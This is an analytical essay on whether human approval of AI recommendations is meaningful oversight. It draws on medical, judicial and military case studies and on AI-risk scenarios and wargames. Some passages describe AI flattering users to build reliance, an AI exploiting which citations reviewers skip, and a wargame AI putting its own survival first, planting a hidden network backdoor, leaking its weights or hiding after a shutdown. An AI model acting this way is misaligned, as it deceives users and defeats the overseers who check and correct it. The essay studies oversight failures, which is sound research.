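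Oberman's model leaves out one useful kind of checking. A driver who sees an unexpected turn on the screen may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose another way around it. People who use advice this way, as evidence for their own plans, lose no more than the model predicts and perhaps much less.

### Replacing the adviser

A boss who can't judge each proposal might still dismiss an adviser who serves her badly, but she must first notice that he does. Suppose the adviser's favourite project is the same as hers with probability *a*, and is otherwise worth nothing to her. She catches him proposing the wrong one only when both of them know the facts and they disagree, which has probability *E* × *e* × (1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.2, the boss who knows the facts half the time catches him in more than one decision in three, and the boss who almost never knows them catches him in about one in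 140. So she needs the same knowledge to find a better adviser as she does to make good use of a refusal. She might learn more from results, if they arrive soon enough and she knows what a better adviser would have achieved.

Replacing advisers could also weaken their incentive to flatter, because an adviser that expects to leave soon has less to gain from building reliance. In Oberman's example with no time limit, a random chance of replacement of just over 4 per cent a round would be enough to make flattery unprofitable, provided the adviser didn't care what happened after it left. But real bosses tend to keep the advisers they like, which rewards flattery. To do better, a boss would have to judge her advisers by their results, using information that didn't come from them.

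## How people behave when machines recommend and humans approve

Unlike the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, real reviewers get tired, trust confident answers, and often never find out which approvals were mistakes. Researchers have studied them mainly in clinics and courts, and more recently in ordinary chatbot conversations. Much of the AI in these experiments was weaker than what people use in late 2026, so they are better evidence about reviewers than about machines.

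### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, and two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

By one definition, an AI disempowers someone in a particular situation to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Suppose a person has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The AI might wrongly tell them that the forest is scrubland, talk them out of caring about it, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

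The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person valued, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had a Claude model rate conversations from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or the user might hand over decisions in many parts of life.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted values or for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

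The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted ("it wasn't me"). These figures are probably too low, since few people go back to tell a chatbot that its advice turned out badly.

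To track the trend over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise took several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings. The rise is therefore weak evidence that people in general are deferring more.

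Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential more thumbs up than average, which is the kind of reward that makes flattery advantageous in Oberman's model. Ratings fell below average when users showed regret about something they had done. But users who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false. A company that relied on ratings to detect the problem would miss these cases.

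The study can't show whether leaders defer to AI, because it covers one company's consumer product, looks at each conversation separately, and doesn't identify who is typing. A minister would probably also have officials and opponents arguing with her, unlike most of these users. The study's definition of empowerment also leaves out power, so someone with accurate beliefs who acts on her own values counts as empowered even if everyone ignores her. The study therefore bears on whether people use their own judgement, but hardly at all on whether their choices change the outcome.

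### Whether doctors catch wrong advice

Experiments can test deference more directly, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several with doctors. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

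In this experiment, the researchers invented the AI's suggestions and made them wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use would be. The radiologists also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice against the evidence in front of them, but not how often they do so at work.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. They seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

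There is little evidence so far that training or explanations make people less likely to be misled by bad AI advice. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when some of the advice contained planted errors. All of them had taken the course, so the trial didn't test whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that showing physicians an AI's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, although the estimates were extremely imprecise.

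Some of this deference has little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases. So replacing a trusted adviser with an AI may leave people about as gullible as before. But one AI can give thousands of people the same wrong answer at once.

Experiments without a good comparison group can exaggerate the problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 consultations that 13 family doctors held with simulated patients. The doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with AI suggestions on the screen, and in 62.3 per cent without them. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors'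 leading diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time.

The AI also ran in the background for doctors who couldn't see it, and 38.8 per cent of their diagnoses matched its wrong suggestions too. The cases were hard, and people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. Obedience therefore explains at most the difference of 17 percentage points between the two groups, which could have arisen by chance in so small a study. One author works for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it had no reference material, which probably makes the AI look more helpful than it is.

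### Judges who override

Judges defer to machines less than the radiologists in that first experiment did. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges who received advice from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, followed it 70 per cent of the time. Other studies also found frequent overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, but gradually returned to their earlier practice.

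Judges who override an algorithm show that they have real authority, but they may still be wrong. In laboratory experiments, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. In one study of 62 judges, some beat the algorithm. They were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult, and they may have been better at picking out what mattered in information the algorithm lacked. When researchers gave a model this extra information, it became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. With so few judges, this evidence is only suggestive.

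So the freedom to refuse a machine's recommendations improved some judges' decisions and worsened others'. A rule that a human must have the last word doesn't distinguish between the two groups. A court could tell them apart by recording overrides and checking how they turned out, although it would never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released.

### When the pair beats either one

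In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to outperform both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for human approval, because reviewers will increasingly oversee AIs that outperform them.

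In a trial that Sánchez describes, fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

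American courts issue millions of default judgments each year, in which a person loses a case by not responding. Many involve debts, and the court is supposed to check the paperwork before ruling for the creditor. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that about 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had such defects, so human approval there was already close to a formality without AI.

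The researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement and cites the passages it relied on, so a reviewer can look them up. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and twelve cases each. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than students without it, and a quarter faster. The assistant helped most when students had to search many pages for a single fact. Errors about the balance of the debt, for example, fell by 62 per cent.

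The students also seem to have improved on the AI's accuracy. For the requirement about the debtor's address, students alone were right 85 per cent of the time, the AI alone 89 per cent, and students using the AI 92 per cent. Students using the AI did better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, although the advantage wasn't statistically significant. They followed some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

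A court would want to test this with its own staff before relying on it, because they have more experience than the students and much less time. The students had up to ten minutes per case. With four minutes, they might have checked fewer citations and approved more of the AI's recommendations. Or the AI might have helped them more, because they could not have found the evidence in that time on their own.

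### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of doctors working with AI took place in a real screening programme in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or an AI-supported one. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

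Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. The false alarm rate was the same, and those using AI had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

A screening method could look good because it finds harmless cancers early while missing dangerous ones. The trial therefore also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, which is 12 per cent fewer with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support was not much worse by this measure, and they did, but they did not show that it was better. The trial tested only one AI system in one country and did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

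The study is strong evidence that a human–AI arrangement can serve patients well, but weaker evidence that human approval made it work, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. The radiologists might have corrected many of the AI's errors or introduced some of their own. Each radiologist had the final say on the image in front of her, but the AI decided which mammograms got a second human reader, and so largely determined how much human attention each one received. The women apparently benefited from this.

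### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

American forces were using Maven, an intelligence system made by Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of under 87 seconds per target.

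This does not mean that an officer had only 87 seconds to consider each target. If one person spent half an hour on each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 21 people working in parallel could complete in 24 hours. Planners may also have chosen many targets weeks or years earlier. We can tell from the rate of strikes that review would have needed a large staff, but not whether there was one.

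The published account of what went wrong comes mostly from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter post, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The title overstates the findings, which list flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts as well as overreliance on AI.

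A Chinese summary of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives more detail. American intelligence had classified the site as military many years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

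If that account is right, the staff relied on the software for a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform. More time would not necessarily have saved the school. An officer who looked only at the target's entry in the main database could have spent an hour on it and found nothing wrong, though she would have learned more from a minute with a recent photograph.

Palantir has also said there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike, if any (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human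 had made the final decision at Minab too.

Both men may well be right, but a person can make the final decision while having almost any degree of real authority over it. Nobody has established in public who approved the strike, what that person saw, how long they had, or whether they knew they were relying on Maven to check the data. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, but how much it contributed is unresolved. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings.

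Whoever approved the strike could presumably have refused, so the approval probably passes the first test for a decisive choice. It fails the test of reversibility because a strike can't be undone. The evidence needed to apply the test of own judgement is missing, although stale data would have left the approver in much the same position as the health minister who couldn't know that a study was missing from her briefing. Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but that would not rule out such a strike.

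### When the AI chooses better

In the radiology and targeting cases, reviewers could in principle see something that the AI had missed. That becomes harder as AI overtakes experts at judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared people and AI models on one narrow kind of judgement, choosing experiments in AI research. Participants worked on eight research problems, such as how to select data for training a language model, and each had 40 hours of computing time on one chip. They designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison.

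The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard, though the uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37 times). An attempt cost an average of $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

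No human approved the models' experiments, so *TasteVal* measures only what a reviewer would have to judge. An expert who had to approve each experiment would sometimes reject one that was better than her own idea. But the experts were better at telling whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest expert began by measuring how much the scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A reviewer might therefore contribute more by asking for a repeat than by choosing the next experiment.

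The problems also had the unusual advantage of a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. They didn't test whether AI can pick problems worth solving. Large political decisions have no such score. Human judgement may hold up longer on them, but that will also be harder to show.

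### What makes approval worth having

In the cases where reviewers added something, they had a way to check the machine's output. The law students had time to check, and they knew from the citations where to look. Radiologists see the whole mammogram as well as the AI's marks on it, so they have evidence of their own.

Some arrangements deliberately protect that independence. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists judged each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than two radiologists alone. It also avoids the problem of the NHS readers, who looked less carefully when the AI had flagged nothing. But it saves no work at the first reading, so a hospital or an army that buys AI to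 employ fewer reviewers will be reluctant to use it that way.

Reviewers also need to learn when they were wrong. A missed breast cancer is usually discovered eventually, and the Swedish researchers followed participants for two years to count such cases. Hospitals had much poorer feedback on a widely used American system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that hundreds of hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time and had no way to notice the pattern. In the Minab case, analysts had recorded the error seven years before the strike, but their record never reached the database that mattered.

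Reviewers can also lose skill. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies before they began using AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The comparison covers only three months on either side and has no control group, so something else may explain the drop. If AI was the cause, doctors who use it routinely may slowly lose the skill that hospitals depend on to catch its errors.

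*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends making sure reviewers know they may override the system, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, and not penalising their careers for slowing things down. Planted errors seem especially useful because an organisation can count how many its reviewers catch, which would have quickly exposed the radiologists' deference.

The food supplier's manager lost only time by reviewing purchases, but reviewers can also block good proposals. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer blocks 60 per cent of an AI's bad proposals and 2 per cent of its good ones.

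| Bad proposals per 1,000 | Bad proposals stopped | Good proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 |
| 32 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 |

If approving a bad proposal and blocking a good one are equally bad, the review stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 32 proposals in 1,000 are bad. This may soon be true of research experiments, where a bad proposal wastes a few hours of computing. If approving a bad proposal is a hundred times worse than blocking a good one, the review is worth keeping until only about one proposal in 3,000 is bad. Bombing a school is more than a hundred times worse than delaying a strike on a real target, so human approval of strikes could be worth keeping even with a very accurate AI.

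But this assumes that the reviewer still catches 60 per cent of the errors. As an AI improves, its remaining errors are likely to be the ones people find hardest to see. If the reviewer caught only 0.6 per cent of them, that would cancel out the hundredfold difference in cost, and the review would again be worthwhile only if more than 32 proposals in 1,000 were bad. People also seem more likely to go along with an AI when its output is harder to check, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

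*Confirmation bias* (2025) examined this difficulty in two studies of people judging the output of an AI that they know is right most of the time. The paper is part of research on "scalable oversight", which looks for ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves, and it concludes that giving such judges useful help is hard. More time helps only if the reviewer could eventually follow the argument. Independent information still helps when a fact settles the matter, as a photograph would have at Minab, however clever the AI is. Planted errors help less, because somebody has to know the right answer to plant them.

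None of these experiments involved an AI that was trying to get a bad proposal approved. The wrong advice was either an unintentional mistake or one researchers had inserted without regard to who would read it. An AI like Agent-5 would know which citations its reviewers look up and which they skip. A reviewer's record of catching ordinary mistakes would then be a poor guide to how many deliberate ones she would catch.

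## Do stories about human deciders make oversight look stronger than it is?

Scenarios of advanced AI give people most of the important scenes. That might leave readers with too much faith in human oversight, and the worry behind this combines three claims:

- Scenarios cast humans as the deciders.
- This casting makes readers overestimate human leverage.
- As a result, people who plan for advanced AI put their effort in the wrong places.

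Each claim needs its own evidence, because a scenario could include a president in every scene without misleading anyone, and strategists could misdirect their effort for reasons unrelated to stories.

The first claim is largely true of the best-known scenarios. AI 2027 branches at a committee vote, and AI 2040 follows a president who is assumed to make good choices. Games about the future of AI are similar. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe an early version of Intelligence Rising, in which players play governments and AI companies. They wanted players to face difficult decisions "from a position of power". They acknowledge that this neglects people on the margins and forces that no single actor controls.

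Some scenarios are exceptions. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind and centres on a contest among the AIs. The race ending of AI 2027 also shows human decisions becoming a formality. Nobody seems to have counted how often scenarios make people the deciders, so the first claim rests on a handful of prominent examples.

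### What detailed stories do to probabilities

No published study seems to have tested the second claim directly on AI strategists. A fairly simple test would be to describe the same events to two groups, to one through a president's decisions and to the other through trends in employment, computing power and military automation. Researchers could then ask both groups how much the president's choices mattered. For now, the nearest evidence comes from research on other subjects.

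In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations that year. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since it is one of the ways a suspension could happen. But *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reported average estimates of 0.47 per cent for the combination and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it supplied a reason for it.

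The leverage of a choice is the difference between the probability of success after the right choice and after the wrong one. Detail that makes success seem more likely therefore doesn't necessarily exaggerate leverage, because it could raise both probabilities equally. A scenario with two endings could be more misleading if it describes in detail both success after the right choice and disaster after the wrong one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true probabilities of success are 0.4 and 0.2. If the two stories move a reader's estimates to 0.5 and 0.1, the choice appears to have a leverage of 0.4, twice the true value of 0.2.

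In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes testing scenario exercises on political experts. In one, specialists imagined in detail how Canada might hold together and how it might break up. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes tended to add up to more than 1. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this error than experts who explained everything with one big idea.

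Such an exercise could make futures in which oversight fails seem more likely, as well as those in which it works. But *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), by Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, bears more directly on how much influence people seem to have. Experts who thought through the different ways the Cuban missile crisis could have ended in war came to see its peaceful ending as less inevitable. Imagining alternatives in detail can evidently make an outcome seem more open. It might also make the people in charge seem more important, though the experts could have been correcting an earlier belief that peace was inevitable.

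### Leaders get the credit, and sometimes deserve it

People seem especially inclined to credit or blame leaders for dramatic results. In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich examined Wall Street Journal headlines about 34 American companies and found more emphasis on leadership when companies were doing well. In experiments, people read short accounts of a company's results and rated possible causes. Participants gave leaders more of the credit or blame when the results were very good or very bad than when they were middling.

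If readers treat scenarios the same way, they might attribute endings as extreme as extinction or the end of poverty to a president, even if the story gave other causes equal weight. But Meindl and his colleagues measured only how much credit people gave leaders, not how much the leaders deserved.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Economic growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain. Because the timing of such deaths usually has nothing to do with the economy, this is evidence that the change of leader mattered. They estimated that replacing a leader with one who was a standard deviation better raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make the economy about 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

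The effect was strong in autocracies, particularly where the leader faced few constraints, but Jones and Olken could not detect it in democracies. A secretive AI project run by a few executives and officials resembles an autocracy in this respect, so the study supports the idea that its leaders could have a great deal of leverage. But the leaders who died had human advisers and officials, so the study provides no evidence about a president whose adviser is a superintelligence. The study also measured the difference between one leader and another, which could be large even if few of a leader's individual decisions mattered much.

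A scenario isn't unrealistic merely because a president changes the outcome. The evidence from growth supports the view that humans have leverage before superintelligence. Inferring that they keep it afterward is a separate and much weaker step.

### Playing a mind better than one's own

Scenario writers also learn from tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis over several rounds. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on more than a dozen such exercises, with hundreds of participants, when they wrote AI 2027. If the exercises make the AI too weak, the scenario may have the same flaw.

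In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one of the project's games. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included a US president, a chief of staff and a single representative of all AI safety organisations. Adler first rolled dice to determine his character's values, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable.

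Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. He also had only thirty minutes to make them, while a single copy of Agent-4 in AI 2027 can do more thinking in three months than a person could in a decade.

One exchange about AI 2027 suggests that such limits can affect the finished story. A critic asked why Agent-4 hadn't prepared for a shutdown by planting a hidden way back into the company's network or letting a competitor steal a copy of it. An AI 2027 author called this the best objection the team had received so far. He thought these plans might be riskier for the AI than they looked. But nobody had tried them in the wargames, and he wrote that "perhaps this is lack of imagination on the part of our players". If the players did miss a good plan, the scenario makes the committee's vote look more powerful than it would be.

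A game can compensate by assuming that the AI succeeds in some way nobody has thought of. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in which the AI openly went rogue and the players shut down AI all over the world. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. In the discussion at the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost, because the AI would probably find a way to rebuild its power. That may be right, but they were judging what a superintelligence could do, and nobody had to work out how it would do it.

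Judgements like this can make the AI too strong. One participant in the AI Futures Project's games reported that AIs could in effect take over early through persuasion, by advising everyone important and exploiting their quarrels, but wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive. The games also simplify the human side. A real president has departments, intelligence agencies and more than half an hour to make decisions, although she may have to deal with a hostile Congress and a war as well.

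Role-play has a respectable record of predicting decisions in human conflicts. Avin and colleagues cite research in which experts and novices predicted decisions badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with one another predicted the real decisions much more accurately. This is a good reason to use games to study how America and China might bargain over AI, but it is much weaker support for a game's account of what a superintelligence would do, because none of those conflicts included a participant far more intelligent than everyone else.

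Designers could instead have an AI play the AI's part. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame that tested whether AI could simulate an adversary, partly because human experts are hard to schedule and bring their own biases. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes games in which people play with or against characters run by language models. An AI player might well find plans that a tired human would miss, but it would also face Adler's problem if it had to portray something much more capable than itself.

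### Who makes the last move

In the main version of the game Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments, two play technology companies, and nobody plays the AI. Each team can usually take only two policy actions a turn. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When a team built the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll usually decided whether it was safe. The roll was typically necessary even if every country had kept an agreement to slow down.

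The designers therefore give players much influence over how the world prepares, but none over what happens after the dice are rolled. Games like this can't make oversight of a superintelligence look strong, because they end before anyone has to carry it out. They could still exaggerate the importance of the actors they include. In early games, the designers tried adding teams that neither developed advanced AI nor governed those who did. These teams had few moves and seldom changed the result. This might reflect how power is really distributed, or only the moves that the game allowed.

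The facilitators report that playing can greatly change people's beliefs. Players became more willing to consider that AI might transform society. Many also became somewhat humbler about strategy after other teams frustrated their plans, and players were often reminded that good intentions were not enough. These lessons count against the idea that taking a powerful role teaches people to overrate their own power.

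But the evidence for this change is thin. It consists of the impressions of three facilitators who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups also contained people who already worked on AI or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues said a more rigorous study, with surveys and interviews of players, would follow.

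Players at RAND, an American research organisation, had even less control over how the story ended. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which current and former officials, analysts and other researchers played the President's senior security advisers. They first responded to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. The AI followed a script and never communicated, and the session ended with the players' recommendations, so nobody found out whether the advice would have worked.

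Though cast as deciders, many of these players thought that today's tools would be inadequate and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far. They wanted the government to prepare in advance.

The players' priorities are more relevant to the third claim, that stories misdirect effort. They asked for faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. All three would help a government cope with an AI that had already escaped, but none would make the next AI less likely to try. However, the organisers had set out to learn which capabilities and plans officials would want in a crisis, so the answers partly reflect what the players were asked. Anyone who based a whole budget on these answers would be limiting the solutions they considered to those that fit the exercise.

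A participant in two of the AI Futures Project's games reported opposite outcomes. In the first, the American government was competent and very worried about AI, and people won easily by pausing development. In the second, the Chinese government had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power than America and little to offer a country that expected to win the race. Two games prove nothing by themselves, and the project's Daniel Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly. Still, the contrast is a warning against concluding from a scenario that the world just needs one wise leader, because it may matter a great deal which country that leader governs.

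### Passing the problem to someone else

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has another explanation for why thoughtful people might misplace their effort. In conversations about the paper, he has repeatedly met what he calls a "shell game". When he says automation could take away people's economic power, his listeners reply that the state will redistribute the income. When he says the state will need its citizens less, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it. When he says AI could change culture too, they look to the economy or the government for a solution. He finds this especially common among specialists in one of these fields.

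Each reply is reasonable by itself, but together they may count the same protection several times. Suppose that the economy, the state and culture each have a 20 per cent chance of failing to protect people's influence (invented figures again). If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If all three depend on people being useful, and fail together when that ends, the chance is 20 per cent. A specialist who studies only the state could estimate its chance of failure correctly and still be wrong by a factor of 25 about the chance that all three fail.

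Kulveit also describes a "flinch", in which people follow the argument and then turn to a more familiar risk or a technical detail. Some alignment researchers tell him that aligned AI will solve the problem later, or that everyone is doomed anyway. He objects that by then, weaker AI may have changed the companies and governments that build the aligned AI. He suspects that researchers also avoid the subject because of career and funding pressures.

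He wasn't writing about how scenarios cast their characters, but a scenario can also shift the problem onto a wise president. Someone who doubts that companies will restrain themselves may assume that the president will restrain them, without asking who advises the president or whether officials can still carry out the order.

Several people who discussed his argument online preferred simpler explanations for why people ignore it. One said that most people hear a short summary, think it is wrong and don't trust the author enough to read further. That person stopped reading after the executive summary, expecting faster progress in AI and more concentrated power than the paper assumes. Another spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and found it hard to understand, despite knowing the authors and much of the related work. People ignore most arguments because they lack time, which could explain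 why they ignore this one even if they have no special reluctance to consider it.

Commenters also objected to the argument itself. One asked why modern economies support so many people who don't work, if institutions look after people only when they are useful. Another replied that workers care about relatives who can't work, which leaves open what would happen if hardly anyone worked. A third wanted detailed examples of how people would lose influence. That request is sensible, but such examples would be the kind of story that Tversky and Kahneman's analysts might have found too convincing.

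Kulveit says he doesn't really know what is going on in these conversations, and he is describing people who disagreed with him, so his account is weak evidence about their motives. The point about shared causes is stronger, because anyone can check whether two supposed safeguards depend on the same thing without knowing why somebody overlooked that dependence.

### Writing for people who can act

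Writing scenarios about decisions makes sense because the intended readers have decisions to make. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, built its scenarios for policymakers and says they highlight "critical decision points". It started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could greatly speed up AI research and whether America and China would enter an arms race. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

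Stories chosen this way are not meant to be a fair sample of possible futures. For example, the team left out a future in which anyone can download very powerful AI and no large-scale misuse follows. It says this future isn't unlikely, but left it out because misuse matters more for policy. It also decided against giving each scenario a likelihood, so that readers would concentrate on the choices leading to each one.

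The scenarios don't promise that oversight will work. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* warns that AI progress could outstrip human oversight, and that human feedback may no longer be enough to guide more capable models. One of its ten endings is called "Loss of Control". CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped to create the game, says in *Intelligence Rising* that the designers wanted decision-makers to be able to "stress-test their assumptions". Scenarios can concentrate on what people can do without predicting that they will succeed, just as a fire drill doesn't predict how many people would survive a fire.

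This is a sound defence of the authors, but their readers can still be misled. A government that has to divide a budget needs to know roughly how likely each future is and how much each choice would change it. If the authors don't give estimates, officials will make their own, perhaps just after the sort of exercise that misled Tetlock's experts. Authors could reduce the problem by stating at each turning point how much they think the choice matters. They could also add a version in which the person chooses well and the outcome is still bad.

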